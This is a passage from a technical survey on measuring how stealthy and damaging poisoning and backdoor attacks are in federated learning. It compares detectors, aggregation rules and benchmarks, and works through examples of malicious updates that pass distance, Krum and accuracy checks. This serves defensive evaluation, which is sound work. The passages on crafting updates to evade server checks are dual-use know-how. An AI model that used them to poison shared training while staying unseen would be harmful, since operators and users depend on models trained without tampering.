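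The prediction that half the cosines are negative also fails for the filter that Che and colleagues use, because their mean includes the client's own update. If the updates were independent noise in a large model, each would have a cosine of about $+1/\sqrt{K}$ with that mean, whether honest or malicious. About half would be negative only if each update were compared with the mean of the other clients' updates. Neither version could pick out a malicious update that looks exactly like noise, but this is true by assumption.

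Some evidence also contradicts the assumption that all updates shrink. *Clustered Federated Learning*, a 2019 study, followed two MNIST clients for 1,000 rounds. When their data conflicted, the average update went to zero, while the larger of the two clients' updates stopped shrinking and even grew. Both clients were honest, but their updates pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out. In such a case, the cosine with the mean is unreliable because the clients' data differ, not because the updates have shrunk to noise.

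The measurements by Gwardys and colleagues don't fit the noise model either. In a network with 62,000 parameters, nearly all cosines between independent random updates would lie within about 0.01 of zero, yet one pair of honest updates reached −0.65. With plain averaging and $\alpha = 0.5$, even a single negative cosine with the mean was rare, as the table above shows. When the server instead used UPGrad, a rule that adjusts the average so that it opposes no client's update, the number of honest clients with a negative cosine to the ordinary mean rose from 0.1 out of 20 in the first round to 4.5 in the sixtieth. So the cosine can become less reliable as training goes on, but how much depends on the aggregation rule. These models had reached only about 57 per cent accuracy, so they may not have been as close to convergence as the argument requires.

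Che and colleagues support their case with a run in which Multi-Krum faced a label-flipping attack. Its protection failed after about 20 rounds, and the attack success rate averaged 42 per cent over the next 30. They conclude that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection, but the attack success rate is a share of test inputs, not of updates. Multi-Krum also compares updates by distance, so the run doesn't test cosine similarity.

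The evaluator therefore needs to check each system for the late-training problem, and can do this by plotting the honest clients' cosines and the relative length of the mean for every round. In rounds where the honest clients have both positive and negative cosines, a negative cosine is not evidence of an attack.

### Harmful updates with ordinary scores

An update can pass all of these tests and still do damage, because each measure reduces thousands or millions of parameters to one number, which very different updates can share. For example, the updates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have norm 1, and both have cosine 0.6 and distance 0.89 relative to the reference (1, 0), yet they move the second parameter in opposite directions. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that malicious updates may keep plausible values,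 distances or directions while making the model worse.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues designed malicious updates to score well on a defence's own similarity measure while differing as much as possible from honest updates in their parameter values. In tests on seven datasets and eight defences, these updates reduced accuracy 1.1 to 9 times as much as two earlier attacks did, even with a single malicious client. To counter the attack, they proposed that the server compute similarity on a random selection of parameters, so that the attacker can't know in advance which ones will be used.

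Evaluators can borrow part of this idea by measuring each layer separately as well as the whole update. A backdoor may need to change only a small share of the parameters, and Che and colleagues point out that the rest can mask those changes when full updates are compared. They expect false labels to show most clearly in the last layer, where the error in the model's answers enters the calculation directly. If the last layer's distance is at the 99th percentile of honest distances and the whole update's is at the 60th, the evaluator should report both.

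## Measuring what a server would notice

A server's response to an update depends on the test it applies and the threshold at which it acts, so measuring the update's distance or cosine isn't enough. The evaluator also has to run a defence and count its decisions.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

In a simulation, the evaluator knows which clients are malicious and can calculate two rates:

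$$D = \frac{\text{malicious updates flagged}}{\text{all malicious updates}} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{\text{honest updates flagged}}{\text{all honest updates}}$$

$D$ is the detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate. $F$ is the false alarm rate, or false positive rate. $D$ means little without $F$, because a server that flags every client has a perfect detection rate. A stricter threshold usually raises both, so a fair comparison of two detectors holds $F$ equal.

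Some papers combine the two into detection accuracy, the share of all clients that the server classifies correctly. If a share $m$ of clients is malicious, it equals

$$mD + (1-m)(1-F)$$

Detection accuracy can be high even when a defence misses many malicious clients. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, a server that flags nobody is 90 per cent accurate. In that setting on MNIST, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 94 per cent for its own defence, which caught only 70 per cent of the malicious clients.

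Two detectors with the same detection accuracy can also behave quite differently. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested FLDetector, the defence that predicts each client's next update, with 30 per cent of clients malicious. Against one mixture of attacks on CIFAR-10, its detection accuracy was 69 per cent. It caught 66 per cent of the malicious updates and flagged 30 per cent of the honest ones. Against another mixture on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the accuracy was 70 per cent, but FLDetector flagged nobody at all. (The paper's columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped, because only then do they reproduce its accuracies.)

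### Accepted updates and their weight

Many aggregation rules never flag a client. For a rule that selects updates, such as Krum, the evaluator can report the share of malicious updates that the rule accepts. For a rule that weights clients, it is better to compare the malicious clients' total weight with their weight under plain averaging. Suppose FLTrust computes a similarity of 0.6 for each of nine honest clients and 0.2 for a malicious one. The malicious client's weight is 0.2/5.6, or 3.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under plain averaging.

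Norm bounding accepts every update but shrinks the long ones. In the earlier example it shrank −19 to −2, so the evaluator should report both that the server accepted the update and how much of its length remained. The median doesn't assign weights to whole clients, so the evaluator can instead count the parameters for which the server adopted a malicious client's value.

### When most flagged clients are honest

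A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if malicious clients are rare. Suppose 0.1 per cent of 100,000 clients are malicious, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent. The server flags 90 of the 100 malicious clients and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged clients, about 8 per cent, are malicious. In general, the malicious share of flagged clients, known as precision, is

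$$\frac{mD}{mD + (1-m)F}$$

With the same two rates, it depends heavily on $m$:

| Malicious share of all clients | Malicious share of flagged clients |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 91% |

This detector would therefore look reliable in a test where 10 per cent of clients are malicious, but more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong in a system where only 0.1 per cent are. For even half of the flags to be correct in that system, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent. An evaluator needs at least several thousand honest updates to measure a rate that low.

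A false alarm does little harm if the server ignores an honest client's update for one round, but more if it bans the client and permanently loses its data. Dou and colleagues have the server ignore a flagged client only for the current round, partly because permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

### Detection over many rounds

A detection rate per round can understate the chance that the server eventually catches a client. If the server flags a malicious client with probability $D$ each time it takes part, and the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one flag in $k$ rounds is

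$$1 - (1-D)^k$$

The same formula applies to honest clients, with $F$ in place of $D$. With a detection rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a malicious client has an 89 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten rounds, and an honest client has a 10 per cent chance. If the server acts only after a second flag, the chance that it acts within ten rounds is 62 per cent for the malicious client and 0.4 per cent for the honest one. But over 500 rounds an honest client is almost certain to be flagged at least once, so the server must require more flags as the number of rounds grows.

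In practice the rounds are not independent. The server may repeatedly flag an honest client with unusual data while never flagging most others. The evaluator should therefore count flags per client in the simulation instead of relying on the formula. Cumulative detection also requires clients to take part more than once, and few do in a large cross-device system.

A server that flags a malicious client in round 400 may already have accepted dozens of its updates. The number of malicious updates accepted before the first flag measures the delay in detection.

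### Stealth against one defence

One detector may miss an attack that another catches. Dou and colleagues compared seven existing detectors on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients that all took part in every round. The table gives the detection accuracy of four of them. In the scaling attack, malicious clients enlarge their backdoor updates. In the mixed attack, some malicious clients do this while others use the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part.

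| Detector | No attack (%) | Scaling attack (%) | Mixed attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 57 | 84 | 89 |
| FLDetector | 65 | 100 | 69 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| DeepSight | 100 | 88 | 86 |

FLDetector completely exposes the scaling attack, but the mixed attack is much stealthier against it. FLAME, which clusters the updates and treats outliers as suspect, classifies the mixed attack slightly more easily than the scaling attack. Because the ranking depends on the detector, an evaluator who ran only one of them could not conclude which attack is stealthier in general.

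The first column has no attacker, so every flag in it is a false alarm. FLAME flagged 43 per cent of honest clients and FLDetector 35 per cent. Evading a detector that flags so many clients would be difficult, but few operators would want to run one. Chen and colleagues make a related objection to papers that infer stealth from evading a given defence, because most real platforms do not use the defences those papers test. A claim of stealth should name the detector, its threshold and its false alarm rate.

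### Two early server checks

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) proposes two checks that a server could apply to each client's update. First, the server adds the update to the global model and measures accuracy on a validation set. It flags the update if this accuracy is much lower than that of the model produced by all the other updates together. The printed formula subtracts the accuracies in the wrong order, so they need to be reversed before it is reused. Second, the server compares the range of distances between the update and the rest with the ranges found among the other clients.

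The test of these checks used Fashion-MNIST and ten clients, one of them malicious, with similar data on every client. The attacker wanted the global model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In the simplest version, the malicious client trained only on that goal and multiplied its update by ten. The attack worked, but the update failed the first check in every round when the accuracy threshold was 10 per cent.

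A second version of the attack also trained on the client's ordinary data and penalised distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round. It passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, so a server that judged each round separately would have accepted most of its updates. Keeping a record across rounds would have shown five failures by the same client. Whether five is suspicious depends on how often honest clients fail at that threshold.

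The third version alternated between attacking and disguising its update, taking more steps to disguise it than to attack. The update's accuracy stayed close to that of the global model, and its distances from the other updates overlapped throughout with the distances between honest clients' updates. Krum selected the update from a version of this attack in 26 of 40 rounds. A random choice among ten clients would have selected it in about four.

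These results showed early on that an attacker can include the server's checks in its training objective. They don't show how well the checks work when clients' data differ. An honest client with data from only two classes may produce a model that does badly on the full validation set, and the accuracy check could flag it.

### Accuracy as an alarm

A server can also monitor the global model's accuracy and raise an alarm if it falls. This takes one test per round instead of one per client. Some evaluations of backdoor attacks therefore measure stealth by the fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

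In *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), one of four clients trains a shared surveillance model to overlook crimes and other abnormal events in dimly lit videos. The researchers call the attack stealthy if the model's average accuracy during the attack is less than 5 points below its average over the five rounds before. They chose 5 because accuracy already varied by 2 to 3 points from round to round without an attack.

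The malicious client attacked either intermittently ("sparse") or in every round ("continuous"). The server used plain averaging or FedProx, a variant in which clients are penalised for moving far from the global model:

| Training method | Attack | Peak attack success rate (%) | Mean fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Sparse | 56.7 | 1.66 |
| Plain averaging | Continuous | 77.1 | 7.51 |
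| FedProx | Sparse | 54.2 | 1.03 |
| FedProx | Continuous | 72.6 | 4.23 |

The threshold is reasonable for an operator who looks at one round at a time, but too generous for one who averages over rounds, as the measure itself does. Suppose single rounds have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that most are within 3 points of the mean. The attack phase appears to have lasted about 30 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the difference between a 30-round average and a 5-round average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the fall of 1.66 points would be more than twice that. Successive models resemble one another, so the true standard error is larger, but an operator could well notice a sustained fall of 4 points.

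Averaging over rounds can also hide a brief drop in accuracy that an operator would see. If an intermittent attack lowered accuracy by 8 points in every fifth round and had no effect in the other rounds, the mean drop would be only 1.6 points. An evaluation should therefore report the largest drop in any round as well as the mean.

The 5-point threshold is also specific to this system, whose test set has 380 videos, so 5 points correspond to 19 videos. In a system whose accuracy varies by 0.3 points between rounds, a fall of 4 points would be obvious. A threshold is easier to apply to other systems if the evaluator derives it from runs without an attack, for example by choosing the fall that would trigger an alarm in 1 per cent of those rounds. Kaur and colleagues did not run a detector on the updates. Their malicious client changes only the parameters that training has altered least, and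 comparing updates parameter by parameter might reveal this.

For backdoor attacks, Chen and colleagues measure stealth by the mean and variability of ordinary accuracy over the last tenth of training. They include variability because a backdoor can make accuracy unstable without lowering its average much. On the Purchase dataset, for instance, they found that the distributed backdoor attack reached a high success rate, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share of malicious clients. Success rates alone would not have shown how conspicuous the attack was. However, a server could notice an attack in any round, so evaluators should check the whole run, not only its last tenth.

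### No clean run to compare with

The operator of a live system has no attack-free run to compare against, because getting one would require the same clients to train again with a guarantee that none of them attacked. If an attack lowers accuracy by a limited amount, the operator may therefore assume that the task allows no higher accuracy, as in the earlier example of the model that reached only 78 to 82 per cent. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that reduces accuracy by an amount the attacker chooses, which can be small enough to escape notice.

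The usual substitute for a clean run is the system's accuracy in earlier rounds, but this comparison can mislead while the model is still improving. Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent when an attack begins and would have reached 78 per cent without it, but instead falls to 69. The loss is 1 point measured against the earlier rounds and 9 points measured against the clean run.

A server that compares each round with the most recent ones can miss a slow decline. Suppose it raises an alarm when accuracy is 5 points below the average of the previous five rounds. An attack that lowers accuracy by half a point per round removes 20 points in 40 rounds, but accuracy is never more than 1.5 points below that average. Comparing each round with a fixed earlier round would reveal this decline, but not the missing improvement in the first example. An evaluator should therefore test an accuracy alarm against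 both a slow attack and one that begins while accuracy is still rising.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) compares each new global model with recently accepted models, one class at a time. In every round, ten randomly chosen clients test the new model on their own data and calculate how the error rate for each class has changed since the previous model. A client votes to reject the new model if these changes are unusual compared with those between earlier models. In the main comparison, five votes were enough for the server to reject the new model and return to the previous one.

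In tests on CIFAR-10, one malicious client tried to insert a backdoor into a model that had already reached over 90 per cent accuracy. The results below cover comparisons with the last 10 or 20 models:

| Who tests the model | Genuine rounds rejected (%) | Attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Server alone | 11–19 | 0 |
| Clients alone | 1–3 | 0–10 |
| Clients and server | 2–4 | 0 |

The clients' votes greatly reduced false alarms. But each setting included at most 15 attacks, and zero misses in 15 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18 per cent. On FEMNIST, comparing with the last 20 models caught every attack, but comparing with only the last 10 caught none.

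Andreina and colleagues note that malicious clients can also vote. They can approve a corrupted model or reject a sound one, so the number of votes required has to be higher than the number of malicious voters the operator expects.

### Secure aggregation

Many of the checks above require the server to see each client's update. But updates can reveal information about clients' training data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks random on its own, but the vectors cancel when the server adds the messages.

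In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent +1 and a malicious one sent −19. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that the sum is −10, which is also what ten clients sending −1 each would produce. It can't calculate an individual client's norm, distance or cosine, so standard versions of Krum, the median and FLTrust no longer work. A stealth score based on those measures doesn't measure what such a server would notice.

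Of the 14 platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, 7 offer secure aggregation, and some of the others offer encryption that can also hide individual updates. Evaluators should therefore state what the server can see. If it can see only the sum of the updates, the relevant evidence is the size and direction of that sum and the behaviour of the new global model. The BaFFLe test uses only the model's behaviour, so it works with secure aggregation.

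When detection applies to rounds instead of clients, the server can reject a flagged round, but it loses the honest updates too and does not learn which clients were responsible. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious and ten take part per round, about 65 per cent of rounds include at least one malicious client. A perfect detector would reject all of those rounds, which would prevent the attacker from corrupting the model but slow its training to about a third of the normal speed. The evaluator should therefore report the share of rounds rejected under attack as well as the detection rate.

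Totals for smaller groups offer a compromise. Suppose nine clients are arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns, and the server sees only the total for each row and column. If one client's update is abnormal enough to make both of its totals suspicious, the server can identify the client from that row and column. With two such clients in different rows and columns, the suspicious rows and columns cross at four places, so two honest clients also come under suspicion. *MUD-PQFed* (2022) uses a grid with any number of dimensions. It gives a theorem that, for the attacks it considers, the method catches every malicious client, and flags no honest ones if there are fewer malicious clients than dimensions. Using smaller groups reduces privacy somewhat, because a total over three clients reveals more about each of them than a total over nine.

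## Why accuracy loss and stealth come apart

A distance or a cosine describes an update when it reaches the server. Accuracy loss appears only after a chain of further steps:

malicious update → aggregate → model parameters → training loss → accuracy

Training is meant to reduce the training loss, which is usually the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. An attack can fail at any step, and most of the reasons have little to do with how unusual the update looked.

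### From the update to the wrong answer

The aggregation rule determines how much of a malicious update reaches the model. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) tested fake clients that sent enormous random vectors to an MNIST model. The updates were equally conspicuous under both aggregation rules tested, but their effects on accuracy were very different. With plain averaging, the model misclassified 90 per cent of the test set, which is no better than guessing. With Multi-Krum, it misclassified 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without an attack.

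A conspicuous update can also do harm under a robust rule. An extreme value still shifts the median, for instance. In another test by Xie and colleagues, very large malicious updates did about as much damage as carefully sized ones under the median, trimmed mean and norm bounding. The very large updates did much less damage under Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which remove whole updates.

Once the server has computed an aggregate $a$, its effect on the training loss $F$ depends on its direction as well as its length. For a small step,

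$$F(w + a) - F(w) \approx \nabla F(w) \cdot a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^{\top} H a$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. An aggregate at right angles to the gradient makes the first term zero, so it does harm only through the curvature.

The curvature of the loss can differ greatly between directions. Suppose a model has two parameters and a training loss of $50x^2 + 0.005y^2$, and training has reached the minimum at (0, 0). Moving $x$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. To raise the loss by the same amount by moving $y$, an attacker would have to move it by 10, a hundred times as far. A server that measures how far the parameters move would detect the change in $y$ much more easily than the change in $x$.

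Some large changes to a network's parameters have no effect on its answers. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the parameters that lead into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged. Conversely, Xie and colleagues point out that when a robust rule guarantees a limit on how far the parameters can move, this does not guarantee a small change in the error rate.

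The last step, from training loss to accuracy, has a threshold. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer stays right. With two classes, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 but makes the answer wrong. An attack can therefore lower a model's confidence for many rounds before accuracy drops. An evaluator can see this by recording test loss as well as accuracy.

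### Cancellation and recovery

Later rounds can undo the damage. As a simple model, suppose that honest training removes 5 per cent of any displacement in each round. The table compares three attacks:

| Attack | Displacement that remains |
|---|---|
| One push of 10 | 0.8 after 50 rounds |
| A push of 1 every round, in unrelated directions | levels off at about 3.2 |
| A push of 1 every round, in the same direction | levels off at 20 |

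The single large push is the easiest to detect and has the smallest lasting effect on the model. The two repeated attacks look equally large in any one round, but one moves the model six times as far as the other. Real models don't recover at a constant rate, and some changes last longer than others. Neurotoxin puts its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so later honest training is less likely to overwrite it.

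Xie and colleagues measured how much malicious updates cancelled each other across rounds in an MNIST model that used trimmed mean. For each malicious update, they counted the parameters whose direction of change had reversed since the previous round. If the directions were random, half would reverse. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10 per cent reversed in each of the first thousand or so rounds, and the model made many errors. Later the share rose above 40 per cent and the model recovered, finishing with an error rate of 5.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without an attack.

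The timing is consistent with reversals weakening an attack, but doesn't prove that they do. Fang's attack pushes against the direction of honest training, and that direction becomes less steady as a model converges. The reversals may therefore be partly a result of convergence.

MPAF, the fake-client attack by Cao and Gong, also had more than 35 per cent reversals throughout, although it always pulls towards the same poor model. A likely reason is that parameters overshoot their target values, which changes the sign of the pull.

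The group's own attack, PoisonedFL, pushes each parameter in the same direction throughout training. Under trimmed mean on MNIST, it raised the error rate to 88.7 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for MPAF. PoisonedFL also chooses the size of its updates differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

The full test of PoisonedFL covered five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including plain averaging. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the attack left the model's accuracy close to random guessing or worse. The test used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, a large share of fake clients for a cross-device system. With 60 fake clients, the attack still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

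### A worked example with a million parameters

An attack can stop a model from learning while its updates lie closer to the honest ones than the honest ones lie to each other. Suppose ten clients train a model with a million parameters, and the following holds:

- Eight clients are honest and have similar data. For every parameter, each sends 0.0001, the change that would improve the model, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
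- The noise is independent between clients and between parameters.
- Two clients are malicious and know the true mean. Both send that mean shifted by 0.0005 in the wrong direction, so they send −0.0004 for every parameter.

Under plain averaging, the expected change in each parameter is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.0001 + 2 \times (-0.0004)}{10} = 0$$

The model makes no progress on average and only drifts with the noise.

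To find the distance between two honest updates, note that each difference contains the noise of both clients, so its average square is $2 \times 0.001^2$. Between a malicious update and an honest one, the difference contains the shift and the noise of only one client. Over a million parameters, the distances are

$$\sqrt{10^6 \times 2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.41 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{10^6 \times (0.0005^2 + 0.001^2)} \approx 1.12$$

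The malicious updates are well inside the honest spread. For any one parameter, the shift is only half a standard deviation of the noise and accounts for just 0.25 of the squared distance of 1.25. But the shift always has the same sign, so averaging doesn't cancel it as it partly cancels the noise, whose sign varies between clients.

Krum does worse than plain averaging here. With ten clients and $f = 2$, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. A malicious update has its identical partner at distance zero and five honest neighbours at a squared distance of 1.25, for a score of 6.25. An honest update has two malicious neighbours at 1.25 and four honest ones at 2, for a score of 10.5. Krum selects a malicious update because its score is lower, and this moves the model backwards. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply because the spread of the honest updates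 is about ten times the length of their true mean.

The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Aggregation rule | Progress per round (% of progress without an attack) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 |
| Norm bounding, maximum length 1.1 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping eight updates | −25 |
| Trimmed mean, two values cut at each end | about −50 |
| Median | about −110 |
| Krum | −400 |
| FLTrust | 100 |

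FLTrust succeeds because it compares the directions of updates. If the server's own update is as noisy as a client's, its cosine similarity is about −0.10 with a malicious update and +0.01 with an honest one. Both values are too far from zero to be chance, because with a million parameters the cosine similarity between unrelated vectors varies by only about 0.001. FLTrust therefore gives both malicious clients zero weight.

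The cosine with a mean of the updates can also expose the attack, depending on which updates go into the mean:

| Reference | Cosine of a malicious update | Cosine of an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates, leaving out the client's own | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| Mean of all ten updates | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| Mean of the other nine updates | −0.14 | −0.004 |

The first reference is available only in a simulation, where the evaluator knows which clients are honest. A real server could use the mean of all ten updates, but if it discarded updates with negative cosines, it would remove the malicious ones only by chance. If it used the mean of the other nine updates instead, the same rule would almost certainly reject every update. In both cases, the cosines of the honest and malicious updates are far apart, so a better threshold would separate them perfectly.

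Several other checks would detect the malicious updates. Their norm is 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the honest ones, so norm bounding does not affect them, but a server that also rejects short updates would catch them. All their values are negative, whereas about 54 per cent of an honest client's values are positive. SignGuard, a defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, examines both norms and signs. The two malicious updates are also identical, so their cosine similarity is 1, compared with about 0.01 for two honest updates.

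The server can detect the attack even by distance if it adds up each client's updates over several rounds. After $k$ rounds with the same true mean, the squared distance between two honest totals is $2k$, and between a malicious and an honest total it is $k + 0.25k^2$. From the fifth round on, malicious totals are farther from honest totals than honest totals are from one another. After 100 rounds, these distances are 51 and 14.

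The distance in a single round is also a poor measure of the harm. Suppose the malicious clients shifted the mean by the same length each round, but in a new random direction. Their updates would still lie 1.12 from the honest ones. Over 100 rounds, honest training would move the model a distance of 10 in the right direction. The random attack would push it only about 1 off course, while an attack that always pushed against the mean would cancel the entire 10.

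Whether this attack is stealthy therefore depends on the test. It passes a distance test in a single round and fails most of the other tests. The separation would be less clean with real clients, whose data differ. Real attackers also have to estimate the honest mean.

### Does evasion weaken an attack?

FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 settings. The models were a small network for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Every client took part in every round. The data was either similar on all clients or divided by a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$.

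Two of the untargeted attacks differ sharply in how much they try to hide. The Gaussian attack sends random noise. Min-Max keeps its distances within the honest spread. These are the mean accuracies across defences, training methods and divisions of the data:

| Dataset | No attack (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Min-Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| MNIST | 95.1 | 66.5 | 60.3 |

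On CIFAR-10, the crude attack reduced accuracy by 20.9 points and the disguised one by 5.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that placing too many constraints on an attack to evade detection may reduce its impact. This is plausible because an attacker who must stay within a limit has fewer harmful updates to choose from. On MNIST, however, the disguised attack did more damage than the crude one.

Separating the results by how the data was divided helps explain the difference:

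| Dataset | Clients' data | Gaussian noise (%) | Min-Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Similar | 61.5 | 89.3 |
| MNIST | Different | 71.6 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 47.6 | 60.8 |

Min-Max was much more harmful when clients' data differed. Honest updates then lie further apart, so the distance limit is looser. How much harm an attacker must give up to avoid detection therefore depends on how far apart the honest updates are. On MNIST with differing data, the limit allowed a very harmful attack.

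A Little Is Enough, which limits how far each value can be from the honest mean, gives clearer support for the claim. It lowered mean accuracy by 37.5 points on MNIST but by only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to a formula that set the permitted deviation too low. An evaluator could test the claim directly by running one attack against one defence and varying only the limit. Comparing Gaussian noise with Min-Max is a less direct test because the two attacks differ in the direction of their updates as well as in the constraint.

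### What an average over defences conceals

A mean accuracy of 50.3 per cent under Gaussian noise could result from every defence losing about 21 points, or from about 6 of the 17 falling to 10 per cent while the others lose nothing. Conspicuous updates would probably produce something closer to the second pattern, because some rules remove them and others let them through. Zhang and colleagues note that simple statistical rules such as Krum and the median handle these attacks well, while some outlier detectors do not.

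Their averages for each defence differ widely. Across all the untargeted attacks on MNIST, mean accuracy was 92.0 per cent with FLTrust, 57.2 with Multi-Krum and 38.5 with bucketing, which divides the updates into small groups before applying a rule such as Krum. Plain averaging reached 62.4 per cent, so on this measure Multi-Krum was worse than no defence. In a separate test on MNIST, raising the malicious share from 10 to 48 per cent lowered accuracy by about 35 per cent with Krum but by only about 1 per cent with FLTrust.

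These averages over attacks don't show which attack defeats a given defence. A server runs one defence, and an attacker who knows or guesses the defence can choose the attack that works best against it. A table of every attack against every defence would show the largest loss for each defence. The table would also need to include each defence's clean accuracy.

### FedSGD and FedOpt

FLPoison tests every combination under both FedSGD and FedOpt, a variant of FedAvg with an adjustable server step size. Zhang and colleagues set the step size to 1, which reduces FedOpt to FedAvg, and weighted clients equally.

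Untargeted attacks generally did more damage under FedSGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Fang and colleagues left these mean accuracies:

| Clients' data | FedSGD (%) | FedOpt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Different | 29.1 | 54.8 |

The attack does not account for all of the gap in the second row, because FedSGD reached only 63.0 per cent on different data without an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent aggregation under FedSGD lets malicious changes accumulate, while several local steps make honest updates more regular. But on CIFAR-10, FedSGD ran for 800 rounds and FedOpt for 500, so this explanation remains untested.

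The paper states that all the untargeted attacks had more impact under FedSGD, but its figures contain an exception. On MNIST, when clients held similar data, the A Little Is Enough attack left accuracy at 88.7 per cent under FedSGD and 53.1 per cent under FedOpt. When clients held different data, the attack did have more impact under FedSGD, where accuracy was 31.6 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent under FedOpt.

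Most backdoor attacks were stronger under FedOpt. On MNIST with similar data, Neurotoxin's attack success rate rose from 15.2 per cent under FedSGD to 74.6 under FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues argue that several local steps let a malicious client build in the backdoor gradually without disturbing ordinary accuracy.

To compare backdoors, they add the attack success rate to the share of clean accuracy that remains:

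$$\text{TAI} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}} + \text{attack success rate}$$

A backdoor that never works and leaves accuracy intact has a targeted attack impact (TAI) of 1 + 0 = 1. One that works half the time and halves accuracy also scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, although an operator would notice it at once. Evaluations therefore need to report the two parts separately.

### Greater harm at ordinary distances

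In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) modified four existing attacks by concentrating each in a small part of the network. After this change, the malicious clients' average Krum scores during training with Multi-Krum closely matched the honest clients' scores and sometimes coincided with them.

The accuracy losses below come from Fashion-MNIST, with similar data on 50 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious. Each loss is measured against a clean run with the same rule, in percentage points, and the arrow leads from the original attack to the modified one:

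| Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 83.4 → 55.8 | 0.3 → 65.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Fang's attack on trimmed mean | 13.4 → 50.9 | 3.4 → 53.3 | 0.2 → 46.9 |
| Fang's attack on Krum | 0.7 → 62.6 | 8.4 → 61.0 | 0.2 → 4.8 |
| Min-Max | 7.4 → 59.3 | 32.6 → 56.3 | 0.3 → 19.6 |

Sign flipping reverses an update and enlarges it. The modification weakened this attack under plain averaging, which has no defense to evade. Under Multi-Krum, however, the original attack did almost no harm, while the modified version ruined the model. The modification strengthened the other three attacks even under plain averaging, so it did more than disguise them.

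The FLTrust column again shows that accuracy loss depends heavily on the test a defence uses. Modified sign flipping reduced accuracy by 65.9 points under Multi-Krum, which compares distances, but by only 0.8 under FLTrust, which compares directions. The modified attacks were also weaker with fewer malicious clients. When 10 per cent of clients were malicious, the losses under Multi-Krum were between 6 and 26 points.

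A server can reject many malicious updates even when their average score matches that of benign updates, so matching averages are no substitute for a measured detection rate. Guo and colleagues call for finer-grained detection because a score for the whole update can hide a change in a small part of it. They also designed a defence with full knowledge of their method, using both distance and cosine similarity, but it did not stop the modified attacks.

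### Accepted updates and the harm they do

Counting accepted updates doesn't measure harm either. Xie and colleagues recorded how many of PoisonedFL's malicious updates two defences accepted on Purchase:

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 32 | 88.9 | 26.4 | 62.5 |
| FLAME | 44 | 87.8 | 71.9 | 15.8 |

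FLAME accepted more malicious updates than Multi-Krum but lost about a quarter as much accuracy, probably because it also shortens long updates and adds random noise to the result, so each accepted update has less influence. Multi-Krum averages the updates it keeps without shortening them. The test didn't switch FLAME's features off one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

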